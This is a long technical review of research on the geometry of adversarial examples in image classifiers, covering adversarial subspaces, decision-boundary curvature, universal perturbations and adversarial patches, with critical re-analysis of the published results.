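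Their own measurements suggest that real classes aren't. They enclosed each class in a box aligned with its principal components and found that the box's volume shrank at least exponentially as the number of inputs grew. With volumes that small, the original bound gives a negative probability for perturbations of realistic size, and so predicts nothing. The targeted version assumes the same kind of spread, so the measured ratios don't confirm the theorem's explanation even where they follow its trend. (The estimate of the volumes is rough, because most of the images in it were altered copies of others.)

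Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the effect of input size comes from high-dimensional geometry together with the way real images are distributed, or from the architecture of the networks. One way to narrow this down would be to attack the networks for 400-pixel images using only patterns that a 64-pixel image can represent. If the required MSE rose to the level of the 64-pixel networks, the extra directions open to the attacker would account for the difference. If it stayed low, the cause would have to be what the networks learn from larger images.

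## Close decision boundaries in many directions around one image

An attack confined to a random subspace has to go farther because the decision boundary is far away in most directions. Researchers have tried to count the directions in which it is close by searching for perpendicular directions from one image that all reach the boundary within the perturbation budget. Average counts range from 1 to at least 50, and they depend on the search method and the budget as much as on the network.

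### Slices through an adversarial direction

*Explaining and Harnessing* (2014) attributed adversarial examples to networks being too linear to resist them. According to Wiyatno and colleagues, this led to the claim that adversarial examples fill continuous stretches of the line that starts at the image and follows the sign of the loss gradient. In a 2016 book chapter, David Warde-Farley and Ian Goodfellow extended this from lines to planes by drawing slices of the input space.

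*The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) cites the chapter as evidence that adversarial examples form a dense region of at least two dimensions instead of scattered pockets. A single flat boundary would produce such a region. In a two-dimensional slice through the image, with one axis perpendicular to the boundary and the other along a direction v parallel to it, the boundary is a straight line and everything beyond it has the wrong label. That region fills half the plane, yet v is not an adversarial direction, because a point moving along v never gets closer to the boundary.

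A direction at an angle θ from n reaches the boundary at distance r/cos θ, which is 1.41r at 45°. The directions 45° to either side of n are perpendicular to each other, so an attacker with a budget of 1.41r has two perpendicular adversarial directions even with a single flat boundary.

The choice of axes also affects what a slice shows. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) drew slices with one axis along an adversarial direction and the other along a random perpendicular one, and reported that 97.9% of the labels appeared nowhere in a given plane. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) used the gradient sign of a network adversarially trained with one-step attacks as the first axis, and took the second from an attack on a different network. The loss on this plane bent sharply close to the image, which made the gradient point in an unhelpful direction.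 A method that uses the gradient to count adversarial directions could therefore find too few on such a network.

### How many directions a flat boundary allows

Tramèr and colleagues generalised the two tilted directions to as many as possible. Let g be the gradient of the loss, and let u₁, …, u_k be perpendicular unit vectors that each keep at least a share α of its length, so that g·uᵢ ≥ α‖g‖. The numbers g·uᵢ are the coordinates of g along these vectors. By Pythagoras, their squares can't add up to more than ‖g‖²:

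kα²‖g‖² ≤ Σ (g·uᵢ)² ≤ ‖g‖².

So k is at most 1/α², rounded down to ⌊1/α²⌋ because k is a whole number. It also can't exceed the number of dimensions, d.

This maximum can always be reached by choosing k perpendicular unit vectors u₁, …, u_k so that the gradient g lies along their diagonal, g = ‖g‖(u₁ + … + u_k)/√k. The component of g along each vector is then ‖g‖/√k, which is at least α‖g‖. For α = 0.2 there are 25 such vectors, each at 78° to the gradient.

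To use this in an attack, suppose the label changes once the loss has risen by γ. In the linear approximation, a step of length ε along uᵢ raises the loss by ε(g·uᵢ), so the attack needs α = γ/(ε‖g‖). (The paper prints this ratio upside down.) For a flat boundary at distance r, the required share is simply r/ε, and the number of equally tilted adversarial directions is

k = ⌊(ε/r)²⌋.

Ten directions need a budget of 3.2r, and 50 need 7.1r. Tramèr and colleagues call the method the gradient-aligned adversarial subspace. They don't know γ in advance, so they try several values and keep the one that gives the most successful directions.

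*Ensemble Adversarial Training* solved the problem for the ℓ∞ norm, which earlier work had left open. Each perturbation follows the gradient's sign at most pixels and opposes it at the rest. With four perturbations, each opposes the sign in a different quarter of the pixels. Any two of them agree on half the pixels and disagree on the other half, so they are perpendicular. Each follows the sign on three quarters of the pixels and opposes it on one quarter, so it keeps half of the full effect. This matches the earlier 1/√k for k perturbations. The construction uses regular Hadamard matrices, which are square tables of 1s and −1s with perpendicular rows and equal row sums. They exist only for certain values of k, such as 4, 16, 36, 64 and 100.

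### The counts of 2017

Tramèr and colleagues tested the method on MNIST with an ℓ2 budget of 5. They counted how many perpendicular directions fooled one network and how many of those also fooled a second. They had also tried other searches, including one that used a second-order approximation of the loss and one that solved a convex optimisation problem within the region where the network is exactly linear. After each success, both searched again among the directions perpendicular to those already found.

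| Search and network type | Directions that fool the first network | Directions that also fool the second |
|---|---|---|
| Second-order, fully connected | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Convex optimisation, fully connected | 2.58 | 0.45 |
| Gradient-aligned, fully connected | 44.28 | 24.87 |
| Gradient-aligned, convolutional | 15.18 | 2.24 |

The first row is what one would expect near a flat boundary. An exact search for the shortest perturbation returns n. Every later direction must be perpendicular to n, so it runs parallel to the boundary and never reaches it, and the search ends with one direction. The gradient-aligned method finds 44 because it never uses n itself. Instead, it divides the gradient equally among many vectors, each just aligned enough with the gradient to reach the boundary. Both counts can be right for the same boundary.

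The number of directions, k, also depends heavily on the budget, ε. MNIST digits have an average ℓ2 length of about 9.2, according to Johnson and Rim, so a budget of 5 allows changes more than half as long as the image. For a flat boundary, k grows with the square of ε, so halving the budget would reduce 44 directions to about 11, and a budget of 1 would leave one or two. Tramèr and colleagues conclude in their abstract that adversarial examples span a space of about 25 dimensions, but that figure applies to two particular networks at one large budget.

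A flat boundary may not account for all 25 directions, however. In a separate experiment on a network with the same design as the second, they moved each image along its attack's direction and reached the boundary at an average distance of 1.64. A flat boundary at that distance would allow nine directions. Averaging could explain part of the gap, since images very close to the boundary have very large counts (the most vulnerable ones had over 200 on the first network). The attack's direction may also have missed the nearest point of the boundary.

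They then drew random perturbations of length 5 from the span of the directions they had found. These fooled the two fully connected networks 99% and 89% of the time, and the two convolutional networks 80% and 63% of the time. Such high rates would be surprising if the directions could be combined with weights of either sign, because half of all vectors in the span would then point away from a flat boundary and only about a sixth would reach it within the budget. With only positive weights, a typical combination points close to the gradient, which is the best direction for reaching the boundary. The 99% rate probably comes from positive combinations, so it doesn't show that the whole linear span is adversarial.

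More than half of the directions transferred between the fully connected networks, but only about one in seven transferred between the convolutional ones. Each direction contains just enough of the first network's gradient to fool that network, so even a moderate difference between the two networks' gradients can make it fail on the second. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) found that the perturbations that fool two models are more similar when the models' gradients are better aligned.

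### How clipping changes the angles

Paiton and colleagues object that the vectors Tramèr and colleagues used in 2017 were no longer perpendicular when they reached the network. Pixel values must lie between 0 and 1, and Tramèr and colleagues clipped any value outside that range to the nearest limit, which can change a vector's direction. For example, an image with two pixels, (0, 0.5), might be given the perpendicular perturbations (0.3, 0.3) and (−0.3, 0.3). The second would make the first pixel negative, so clipping changes that perturbation to (0, 0.3), and the angle between the two falls from 90° to 45°. When Paiton and colleagues repeated the method on 100 MNIST images, no two vectors remained exactly perpendicular.

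Exact perpendicularity is a strict test, because clipping a single pixel is enough to fail it. But clipping must be common on MNIST, since *Ensemble Adversarial Training* reports that over 80% of the pixels in an average digit are exactly 0 or 1, and each of these can change in only one direction without being clipped.

The angles matter because the limit ⌊1/α²⌋ holds only for perpendicular vectors. Without that condition, one could add a different tiny change to each copy of n and get as many linearly independent adversarial vectors as there are pixels, all nearly the same perturbation. Clipping could therefore have inflated the count of 44, although nobody has recounted the directions with the angles corrected.

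### Fifty directions on CIFAR-10

Paiton and colleagues avoid clipping by making the pixel limits a condition of the search. For each image x they proceed as follows.

1. Find a perturbation δ₁ that changes the label, keeps every pixel of x + δ₁ between 0 and 1, and is as short as possible.
2. Find δ₂ under the same conditions, and require it to be perpendicular to δ₁.
3. Continue, with each new perturbation perpendicular to all earlier ones.

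They minimise 1/L + κ‖δ‖, where L is the classifier's loss on the perturbed image and κ sets the penalty on the length of the perturbation δ. A general-purpose optimiser solves each step approximately, so the lengths are upper limits on the true distances. The search is greedy, taking the best direction available at each step without considering which directions this leaves for later steps.

They applied it to ResNet-50 and the larger WideResNet-70, each with ordinary and with adversarial training. They tested 100 correctly classified CIFAR-10 images, ten per class. The search found 50 perpendicular adversarial directions for every image, and they stopped it there to save computation. The perturbations became noticeable at about the 20th direction for the adversarially trained network, and only after the 50th for the ordinary one.

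The next table shows how many of 100 images reached the decision boundary within a given ℓ2 budget along the first direction and along the tenth. The counts are calculated from the accuracies that Paiton and colleagues report for the two ResNet-50s.

| Budget | Ordinary, 1st | Ordinary, 10th | Adversarially trained, 1st | Adversarially trained, 10th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46 | 12 | 5 | 0 |
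| 0.25 | 98 | 89 | 12 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 28 | 4 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 19 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 81 |

With a budget of 0.5, an attacker could fool the ordinary network in at least ten perpendicular directions on any of these images. Adversarial training moved the boundary farther away in all of these directions, but with a budget of 2, most images again had at least ten such directions.

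The distances grew with the number of directions, fastest over the first few and then more slowly. The two ordinary networks hardly differed. The WideResNet-70 had the more distant boundary of the adversarially trained networks. Both differences were small compared with the effect of adversarial training.

Paiton and colleagues also drew 100 random directions from the span of the first m directions they had found, and searched along each for the boundary. The average distance to it rose smoothly with m. In most cases the boundary was not much farther away between the original directions than along them, though in some slices it was much farther. They conclude that the boundary is close to natural images throughout large subspaces, which contradicts the idea that adversarial examples are isolated points or that the boundary comes close only in sharp spikes.

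This conclusion is based on only some of the sampled directions. Paiton and colleagues left out any direction that met the boundary only outside the permitted pixel range. This removed up to 60% of the directions for some subspaces of the ordinary network, and up to 40% for the adversarially trained network. In the excluded directions, the boundary is probably far away or absent. The result shows that the boundary stays close over a substantial part of the subspace, but not that it surrounds the image, because half of all directions would reach even a flat boundary, and the result is based on as few as 40% of them.

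MNIST was harder. Paiton and colleagues tested 500 digits and found fewer than 30 directions for over 95% of them. In the ordinary network's six-dimensional adversarial subspaces, the boundary lay outside the permitted range in 90% of the sampled directions. They attribute the difficulty to the many pixels already at their limits. Both the networks and the search differ from those used in 2017, so the lower count doesn't directly refute the earlier count of 44, but it fits the objection about clipping.

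### Why one flat boundary can't explain them

An exact greedy search near a flat boundary would have stopped after one direction. The search was only approximate, so this comparison needs some slack. A perpendicular direction uᵢ reaches a flat boundary at a distance Dᵢ = r/(n·uᵢ). Since the squares of the n·uᵢ can't add up to more than 1,

1/D₁² + 1/D₂² + … + 1/D_k² ≤ 1/r².

This holds regardless of how good the search is. For example, if ten perpendicular directions all reach a flat boundary within 0.25, the boundary is at most 0.25/√10, or 0.079, away.

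For the ordinary ResNet-50, the first direction was longer than 0.1 on 54 images and the tenth was within 0.25 on 89, so both are true of at least 43 images. A single flat boundary could explain these distances only if, on each of those 43 images, the search had missed a point at least a fifth closer than the nearest one it found. For the adversarially trained network, the same reasoning with distances of 1 and 2 gives at least 21 images on which the search would have missed a point more than a third closer. Errors that large are unlikely, because the first distances agree with those from other attacks.

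Several boundaries are a better explanation. A CIFAR-10 image has nine wrong classes, each with its own boundary. If all nine boundaries were flat, each step of an exact greedy search would take the component of one boundary's normal that is orthogonal to the earlier directions, leaving none of that normal for later steps. After at most nine steps, every remaining direction would be parallel to all nine boundaries, so the search would find at most nine directions, not 50. An inexact search could find more than nine, because each imprecise direction leaves a little of a normal for later ones, but the later directions would be progressively longer.

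The rest requires boundaries that bend. Suppose a boundary curves around the image like part of a sphere of radius R, with its nearest point at distance r. A perpendicular direction meets it at a distance D given by

D² + (R − r)² = R²,

so R = (D² + r²)/(2r). For D = 2r, the radius is 2.5r. On the 43 images above, a single curved boundary that accounted for the tenth direction would need a radius of at most about 0.36, which is less than four times the distance to its nearest point.

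Such strong bending may be compatible with the √(d/m) rule, which Fawzi and colleagues proved for random subspaces and boundaries whose radius of curvature is hundreds of times their distance from the image. Their curvature condition is sufficient but not necessary. Also, a random vector usually has such a small component in 50 given directions out of 3,072 that a boundary could bend sharply in those 50 and appear flat along almost any random direction. Consistent with this, Paiton and colleagues found more curvature in adversarial subspaces than in random ones.

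### Measured curvature

To measure curvature, Paiton and colleagues retrained the networks with a smooth activation function, because a ReLU network's boundary consists of flat pieces. At a point on the boundary, they computed the principal curvatures, which measure how much the surface bends in each of a set of perpendicular directions, and ranked them from most positive to most negative. The main analysis covers 50 images and ten adversarial directions per image, but only ten images and eight directions for the WideResNet-70.

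The decision boundary curved more between an image and its adversarial examples than between two real images. Adversarial training flattened it in both places. Every boundary point had positive curvature in some directions and negative curvature in others.

The sign of the curvature matters for explaining the 50 directions. Paiton and colleagues describe positive curvature as the boundary "bowing inward towards x", and add that this requires a radius of curvature larger than the distance to the image at the nearest boundary point. That condition applies to a boundary that curls around the image, so "positive" must refer to this shape. In ordinary networks, however, the average curvature tended to be negative, both in the full space and in the adversarial subspaces. The boundary therefore curved away from the image, on average, near the measured points, which increases the distance to the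 boundary in perpendicular directions.

Curvature could still be part of the explanation. A boundary can curve around the image in a few directions even if the average is negative, and curvature at one point doesn't determine the boundary's shape 90° away, where it may belong to another class. The existing data could help to separate the two causes. For each image and each wrong class j, one could measure the distance rⱼ to that class's boundary with a targeted attack, then sum (rⱼ/Dᵢ)² over the directions that led to class j. This sum can't exceed 1 if the boundary is flat.

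Paiton and colleagues also claim to correct earlier curvature formulas. Let F be the difference between two classes' scores, H the matrix of its second derivatives, ∇F its gradient, and P the projection onto the directions perpendicular to ∇F. A formula used by Poole and colleagues in 2016 takes the curvatures from the eigenvalues of

PHP / ‖∇F‖.

A similar formula in a 2019 thesis by Moosavi-Dezfooli builds P without first scaling the gradient to length 1. Paiton and colleagues tested these formulas and their own on spheres of radius ρ, where every principal curvature should be 1/ρ. Only their formula had no error beyond rounding.

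The thesis formula, as printed, gives average errors of up to about 150,000. The case against Poole and colleagues' formula is much weaker. For a sphere of radius ρ in d dimensions, their formula gives the correct curvature, 1/ρ, for all d − 1 directions along the surface, plus a zero for the perpendicular direction, in which the surface has no curvature to measure. Paiton and colleagues included that zero in their average, which produces an error of 1/(dρ). With ten dimensions and a radius of 1, this is 0.1, the error they report, and their other eight test cases also match. The older formula is safe to use if the extra zero is ignored.

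Their derivation contains an error that would not show up on the spheres. It expresses one coordinate of the boundary as a function of the others, but the printed second derivatives of that function depend on the order of differentiation, which is impossible for a smooth function. The faulty term vanishes for a sphere because the mixed second derivatives of F are zero. It also vanishes if one first rotates the axes so that the gradient lies along the last one. The paper suggests a change of axes for numerical stability, so the published measurements may be unaffected.

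### Which classes lie nearby

Paiton and colleagues recorded the wrong class on the far side of the boundary in each of the 50 directions. They summarised the mix of classes by its entropy, which is zero if every direction leads to the same class and highest if all nine wrong classes are equally common. In the ResNet-50, adversarial training raised the entropy for eight of the ten original classes. For deer it rose from 1.41 to 1.98, but for ships it fell from 1.74 to 1.39. In the WideResNet-70, it rose for only six of the ten, and some of those changes were tiny.

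Paiton and colleagues interpret the wider mix as a weaker link between closeness in pixel space and closeness in meaning, but the perturbations suggest something different. In the adversarially trained network, changes that turned ships into cars added shapes like wheels, and one such image, with a perturbation of length 1.12, could pass for a car at first glance. A horse with a perturbation of length 1.2 was still clearly a horse. Differences between individual classes may be accidental, since the experiment used ten images per class and one trained copy of each CIFAR-10 network. The team used MNIST to check the effect of random starting weights, and found that retraining changed the distances less than switching images did.

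### Directions read from the weights

All of these methods search for directions by attacking the network or following its gradient. Johnson and Rim compute theirs from the network's weights and activations, without differentiating with respect to the input. Their starting point is that a ReLU can be written as a projection. Let z be the values entering a layer's ReLU and v the unit vector along the negative part of z. Then

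ReLU(z) = (I − vvᵀ)z.

For z = (2, −3, −4), the negative part is (0, −3, −4), so v = (0, −0.6, −0.8). The product vᵀz is 5, and z − 5v = (2, 0, 0), which is z with its negative entries set to zero.

Replacing every ReLU in this way turns the network into a product of weight matrices and factors (I − vvᵀ), apart from constant terms. Multiplying out the brackets gives one term without any v, which is the network with its ReLUs removed. In every other term, the input matters only through its component along one of a few directions,

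ψ_ℓ = W₁ᵀW₂ᵀ … W_ℓᵀv_ℓ,

with one direction for each layer of ReLUs. To compute ψ_ℓ, one takes the negative part at layer ℓ and sends it back to pixel space through the transposed weights. Johnson and Rim call this the low-rank Householder expansion, after the Householder reflection, a mirror operation that they use to derive it. Their MNIST network has three layers of ReLUs, and rewriting its two max-pooling steps as ReLUs adds four more, so each image has seven directions.

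The expansion reproduces the network's output at x exactly, but it doesn't necessarily describe how the output responds to a small change, because the vector v also changes with the input. In the example above, raising the second value from −3 to −2.9 leaves the ReLU's output at (2, 0, 0), whereas the formula with v held fixed would change it by (0, 0.064, −0.048). The seven directions therefore need experimental support, and Johnson and Rim provide two tests.

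The first method moves each image forwards and backwards along each of the seven directions separately, by up to 0.3 times the image's length. This fooled the network on 7.79% of the test set, compared with 1.88% for random directions. AutoAttack fooled it on 28.01% with perturbations a third as long, so usually none of the seven directions is close to the best one.

In the second, the removal test, AutoAttack's success rate fell to 9.20% when the span of the seven directions was removed, compared with 25.42% when a random subspace of the same dimension was removed. Johnson and Rim infer that much of the perturbation lies in the span, but a success rate doesn't measure that directly. On its own, AutoAttack succeeded on 11.08% of the images with three quarters of the budget and on about 4% with half. Removing the seven directions therefore lowered the success rate about as much as cutting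 the budget by between a quarter and a half.

If the network is nearly linear and the perturbations follow its gradient, the span would hold between a quarter and a half of their squared length, far more than the 0.9% for a random subspace. It would still leave out most of the perturbation. Near a flat boundary, removing the single direction n would make every perturbation fail. A useful control would shorten each perturbation by the same amount as the projection does, without changing its direction. If the success rate fell as far, the loss of length would be enough to explain the result.

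Johnson and Rim also used the expansion for a faster form of adversarial training, which penalises large responses in the network's output instead of searching for perturbations. It took about as long as adversarial training with 2.8 PGD steps. Against perturbations of up to 0.012 times the image's length, the network was as robust as one trained with 40 PGD steps. At 0.1 it kept 88.47% accuracy, compared with 93.69% for 40-step training and 71.47% for ordinary training. All these experiments used MNIST, and Johnson and Rim do not claim that seven directions, or the method itself, would be enough for larger images.

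## Adversarial directions shared across images and models

The searches in the last section treated each image separately, and Tramèr and colleagues' transfer counts compared two networks on the same image. Different images may also share adversarial directions. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) tested six ImageNet networks. For each network, they found a single vector, with no entry larger than 10 on the 0–255 scale, that changed the predicted labels of 78% to 94% of the validation images when added to them. They attribute the effect partly to a low-dimensional subspace that contains most of the directions leading straight to the decision boundary.

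### Extracting a common subspace

To look for such a subspace, take n images and find the shortest perturbation rᵢ that changes the label of each. It meets the decision boundary at a right angle, so it gives the boundary's normal at that point. Scale each perturbation to length 1 and make the results the columns of a d × n matrix,

N = [ r₁/‖r₁‖ … rₙ/‖rₙ‖ ].

The singular value decomposition (SVD) writes N as UΣVᵀ. The columns u₁, u₂, … of U are perpendicular directions in pixel space, and the diagonal entries σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … of Σ are the singular values. The total squared length of the normals along u₁ is σ₁², the largest for any direction. Since every column of N has length 1, the squares of the singular values add up to n, and σₖ²/n is the average share of a normal's squared length that lies along uₖ. This is PCA without subtracting the mean, because subtracting it would remove part of what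 the perturbations share.

Suppose four images have these normals:

- (0.8, 0.6, 0, 0, 0)
- (0.8, 0, 0.6, 0, 0)
- (0.8, 0, 0, 0.6, 0)
- (0.8, 0, 0, 0, 0.6)

All four vectors share the first coordinate, and each has one coordinate to itself. The singular values are 1.71, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6, so the first direction accounts for 73% of the squared length (1.71²/4). Four random unit vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions would be nearly perpendicular, so their singular values would all be close to 1 and each direction would account for about 25%.

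The 73% is too high for other images because u₁ = (0.94, 0.18, 0.18, 0.18, 0.18) also has small components along the four private coordinates. If a fifth image's normal had components of 0.8 along the shared coordinate and 0.6 along a new, sixth one, only 56% of its squared length would lie along u₁. A shared subspace must therefore be tested on images that were not used to build the matrix.

The singular values and u₁ also do not depend on the signs of the vectors. Reversing the fourth vector leaves them unchanged, but a step along u₁ would then move three images towards the boundary and the fourth away from it. Dohmatob and colleagues analyse a version that uses normalised gradients instead of normals and takes images from only one side of the boundary, where the signs are more likely to agree. Their analysis omits the error from estimating the directions from a limited number of images.

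### Boundary normals of an ImageNet network

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed the singular values for CaffeNet, an eight-layer convolutional network. They fell quickly, whereas those of random unit vectors fell slowly. The plot on the conference poster for *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2017) appears to show 50,000 singular values, the size of the validation set. In theory, the singular values of n random unit vectors in d dimensions lie between 1 − √(n/d) and 1 + √(n/d), or about 0.42 and 1.58 for that many vectors. The first 100 singular directions of the random vectors would then account for at most about 0.5% of their total squared length.

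The team then drew a random vector from the span of the first 100 singular directions of N and added it to images they had not used to build N. Its ℓ2 length was 2,000, about 4% of the length of an average image. It changed 38% of the labels, compared with 10% for an unrestricted random vector of the same length and 85% for a universal perturbation of that length. The 10% figure is also the control for a random subspace, because drawing a random vector from a random subspace is equivalent to drawing one from the whole space.

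Guo and colleagues' results suggest that ImageNet networks respond more to low frequencies than to fine detail, so the singular values would fall faster than those of white noise even if the normals had nothing else in common. A stricter control would use random vectors with the same mix of frequencies as the normals, to show how much of the 38% comes from smoothness alone.

However, 38% is closer to the maximum than it looks. If each image had one flat boundary nearby, a random vector from the subspace would point away from it half the time, so it could not fool more than about 50% of the images, however well the subspace fitted the boundaries. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so a vector that points away from one boundary may still cross another. A single flat boundary per image can't explain the 85% for the universal perturbation.

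*A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2019) repeats the test on MNIST. Random vectors from the first five singular directions fooled an ordinary network on 36% of the images and an adversarially trained one on 1.7%. The singular values fell more slowly for the adversarially trained network, so its perturbations had less in common. The 1.7% fooling rate is weaker evidence of this, because adversarial training makes a network harder to fool in any direction.

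### Flat and curved boundaries

A year later, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017), in *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*, compared two explanations. In the first, the boundary near each image is flat and the normals of all images lie in an m-dimensional subspace. Let every image be at distance 1 from its boundary. Some vector v in the subspace, with a length of at most

√(em)/δ,

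then changes the label of all but a fraction δ of the images when one adds either v or −v. (Here e is 2.718….) For m = 100 and δ = 0.5, the bound is 33. CaffeNet's boundary was typically about 50 units away, judging by the length of random noise needed to fool it, so the budget of 2,000 is about 39 times the distance.

Every linear classifier has such a subspace. The normals to the classifier's decision boundaries are differences between the weight vectors of two classes, so with L classes they span at most L − 1 dimensions, which is 9 for CIFAR-10 and 999 for ImageNet. With m = 999, however, the bound rises to 104 times the distance, far beyond the budget. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues observe that the normals of deep networks typically span more dimensions than there are classes, and conclude that the flat model explains only part of the vulnerability.

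Their second explanation is curvature. Suppose the boundary bends around the image like part of a sphere whose radius is R times the shortest distance to the boundary. By the formula in the last section, a direction perpendicular to that of the nearest boundary point then meets the boundary at √(2R − 1) times the shortest distance. This is within 39 times if R is at most about 750, so a gentle bend is enough. Moving along either v or −v crosses such a boundary, so one vector can fool far more than half of the images if the boundary bends towards most of them along v.

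To find such directions, they used 100 training images and LeNet, a small CIFAR-10 network. At the boundary point nearest to each image, they computed the matrix PHP, which contains the second derivatives of the score difference restricted to directions along the boundary. They averaged these matrices and kept the leading eigenvectors, the directions in which the boundary bends most towards the images. On 1,000 validation images, the boundary still curved towards the image on average within the subspace these eigenvectors span, provided it had few dimensions. Random vectors from this subspace fooled nearly 85% of the validation images, at a fifth of the length required for ordinary random noise to fool most of them. Random vectors from the span of the leading normals did worse.

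(Their matrix lacks the division by the gradient's length that the curvature formulas in the last section include. Images where the scores change steeply therefore count for more in the average, but the sign of the curvature at each image stays the same.)

The curvature towards the images is compatible with the negative average curvature that Paiton and colleagues measured in their adversarial subspaces. They built these subspaces from the shortest perturbations of each image, whereas the 2017 analysis selected directions for their positive curvature.

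It is less certain that the shared subspace is effective because of curvature rather than the normals. If a boundary bends sharply along v, its normal turns towards or away from v from one boundary point to the next. The normals of other images may well have large components along v, so the curved subspace probably overlaps with the span of the normals. Removing that span from the curved subspace and repeating the test would distinguish the two explanations. Adding v and −v separately to the same images would too, because both can work if the boundary is curved, but at most one can if it is flat.

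A subspace with many useful directions would explain why universal perturbations are so varied. Processing the training images in a different order produced a different perturbation, and the cosine of the angle between any two was at most 0.1. Retraining a network on images with ten such perturbations blocked some of the shared directions but left others usable. The success rate of a newly computed perturbation fell only from 93.7% to 76.2%, and it was 80.0% after a second round of retraining.

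### Perturbations as combinations of shared directions

A universal perturbation ignores the image, and an ordinary one starts from nothing for each image. Patracone, Anquetil and colleagues (2024), in *Linear Modeling of the Adversarial Noise Space*, propose a model between the two, called LIMANS. It writes the perturbation of image i as

δᵢ = Dcᵢ,

where the M columns of D are directions shared by all images and cᵢ holds M coefficients specific to the image. With M = 1, every image gets a multiple of the same vector. With M = d and independent columns, the model allows any perturbation at all. Patracone and colleagues learn the directions by gradient descent instead of reading them off an SVD, so the directions can fit the goal of changing labels. An earlier model, *Adversarial Dictionary Learning*, likewise builds attacks from a dictionary of universal ones.

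On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, Patracone and colleagues report that their attack has a high probability of success and transfers significantly to other networks. How strongly this suggests shared structure depends on M, the number of directions the attack can use. By the √(d/m) rule, an attack limited to 500 directions could often succeed on CIFAR-10 even if the directions were arbitrary. Success with ten would be much more surprising. A test for shared structure should compare learned directions with random ones at the same M and the same perturbation budget.

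In *The Data-Driven Transferable Adversarial Space*, Liu and Canu (2024) use a greedy algorithm to learn a shared space, also on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They describe the space learned on one network as model-agnostic, and find that an ordinary network's space is a subset of an adversarially trained network's space. They infer that the data distribution is the underlying cause of adversarial examples.

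The second finding fits the slower decay of singular values on MNIST. If an adversarially trained network's perturbations spread over more directions, the subspace they span can contain more of another network's subspace. But a larger subspace also overlaps more with any other by chance, so the overlap would have to clearly exceed m/d to show that the two networks have something in common. Even then, the subspaces of networks trained on the same images could overlap because of the networks' shared design.

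### Principal components of adversarial patches

An adversarial patch is a small picture that hides an object from a detector, a network that finds and labels objects in a scene. Its pixels can take any value, so it doesn't have to be faint. In *Eigenpatches*, Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2023) trained 375 patches to hide people from the detector YOLOv7, ran PCA on them, and rebuilt each one from its leading components. They measured the effect by mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 for how well the detector finds and locates people.

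| Patches on the people in the test images | Detection score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.73 |
| Plain grey | 0.74 |
| Rebuilt from 2 components | 0.63 |
| Rebuilt from 8 components | 0.58 |
| Rebuilt from 64 components | 0.57 |
| Rebuilt from 256 components | 0.51 |
| Original trained patches | 0.46 |

The grey patches show that covering part of a person isn't enough to hide them. Eight components produced over half of the original patches' effect, and the next 56 added almost nothing. The result for 256 components is weak evidence about compression, because the average of any 375 pictures plus 374 components is enough to rebuild them all exactly.

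Another of their experiments makes the eight components harder to interpret. When Bayer and colleagues computed the PCA from only two patches and rebuilt all 375 from the resulting two components, the detection score fell to 0.52, about as low as with 256 components from the full set. They suggest that the rebuilt patches resembled one of the two used to compute the PCA. A rebuilt patch can therefore work well without resembling its original, so its success doesn't show that the original lay in the subspace.

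Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2024), in *Traversing the Subspace of Adversarial Patches*, compared PCA with two autoencoders on the same 375 patches. PCA represented each patch with 64 numbers, and each autoencoder used only two. Grey patches lowered the detection score from 0.96 to 0.84, and the original patches lowered it to 0.57. The PCA versions lowered it to 0.70, and the autoencoder versions to 0.73 and 0.72. Each method therefore kept between two fifths and just over half of the original patches' effect beyond that of the grey patches.

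Bayer and colleagues conclude that more sophisticated methods have no advantage over PCA, and see the results as further evidence that patches lie near a low-dimensional manifold. But one of the autoencoders failed to reproduce most patches. Many of its outputs were nearly identical, yet they worked about as well as the more faithful PCA versions. A few typical patterns would explain this without a subspace of many useful directions. The 375 patches also came from only five combinations of training settings, and patches with the same settings had similar effects inside the detector, so some of the leading components may only distinguish the settings. Testing the average patch for each combination of settings, and reconstructing patches left out of the PCA, would show how much the components add.

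### Low rank within an image and across images

Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation*, argue that adversarial perturbations are inherently low-rank. They prove, for one image at a time, that the shortest perturbation for a nearly linear network lies in the span of the gradients of the class scores at that image, which has no more dimensions than there are classes. But the gradients change from image to image, so the proof does not limit how many dimensions the perturbations of many images occupy together.

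Their main measurement also appears to concern single images. They treat each colour channel of a perturbation as a matrix, much as Jere and colleagues treated a whole image, and compute its singular values. When they kept only the largest 20% of these, the median length of successful perturbations rose from 2.27 to 2.44. If they had to lengthen the reduced perturbations to make them work again, the linear model implies that the part they kept held about 87% of the squared length. In a large square matrix of pure noise, the largest 20% of the singular values hold about 54%. The perturbations therefore have more regular rows and columns than noise does, but two images can each have a low-rank perturbation without sharing any direction.

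One of their experiments addresses sharing across images. They computed gradients on 9,000 ImageNet images with DenseNet-121 and used them to build a search space for attacks on other networks. Searching the space of the top 9,024 principal components gave results similar to searching without a subspace. A convolutional autoencoder trained on the same gradients did much better.

The PCA had more components than there were images. If each of the 9,000 images supplied one gradient vector, there would be at most 9,000 directions, or 8,999 after subtracting the mean. Liu and colleagues don't state how many vectors they took per image, but they may have split the gradients into colour channels or other parts. With so many components, the PCA may have kept almost everything in the sample, including noise that fewer components would have left out.

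For images with 150,528 coordinates, 9,024 directions make up 6% of the dimensions. If they had contained much more than 6% of the attacked network's gradient, random steps within them should have been noticeably more useful than random steps in the full space. The PCA result therefore suggests that these directions overlap with the gradient about as much as randomly chosen ones would. CaffeNet's first 100 singular directions did far better, but they came from the attacked network itself, and the test used only the strongest of them. Repeating the PCA experiment with only the first 100 components would show whether the leading directions carry over between networks and the later ones dilute their effect.

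The autoencoder may succeed because its decoder favours smooth patterns, rather than because gradients lie on a curved surface that PCA misses. The decoder starts from a coarse grid and doubles its size four times, which favours smooth patterns whatever the training data. Guo and colleagues found that smoothness alone makes a search space more effective. A fixed low-frequency subspace with the same number of dimensions would therefore be a fairer comparison than PCA.

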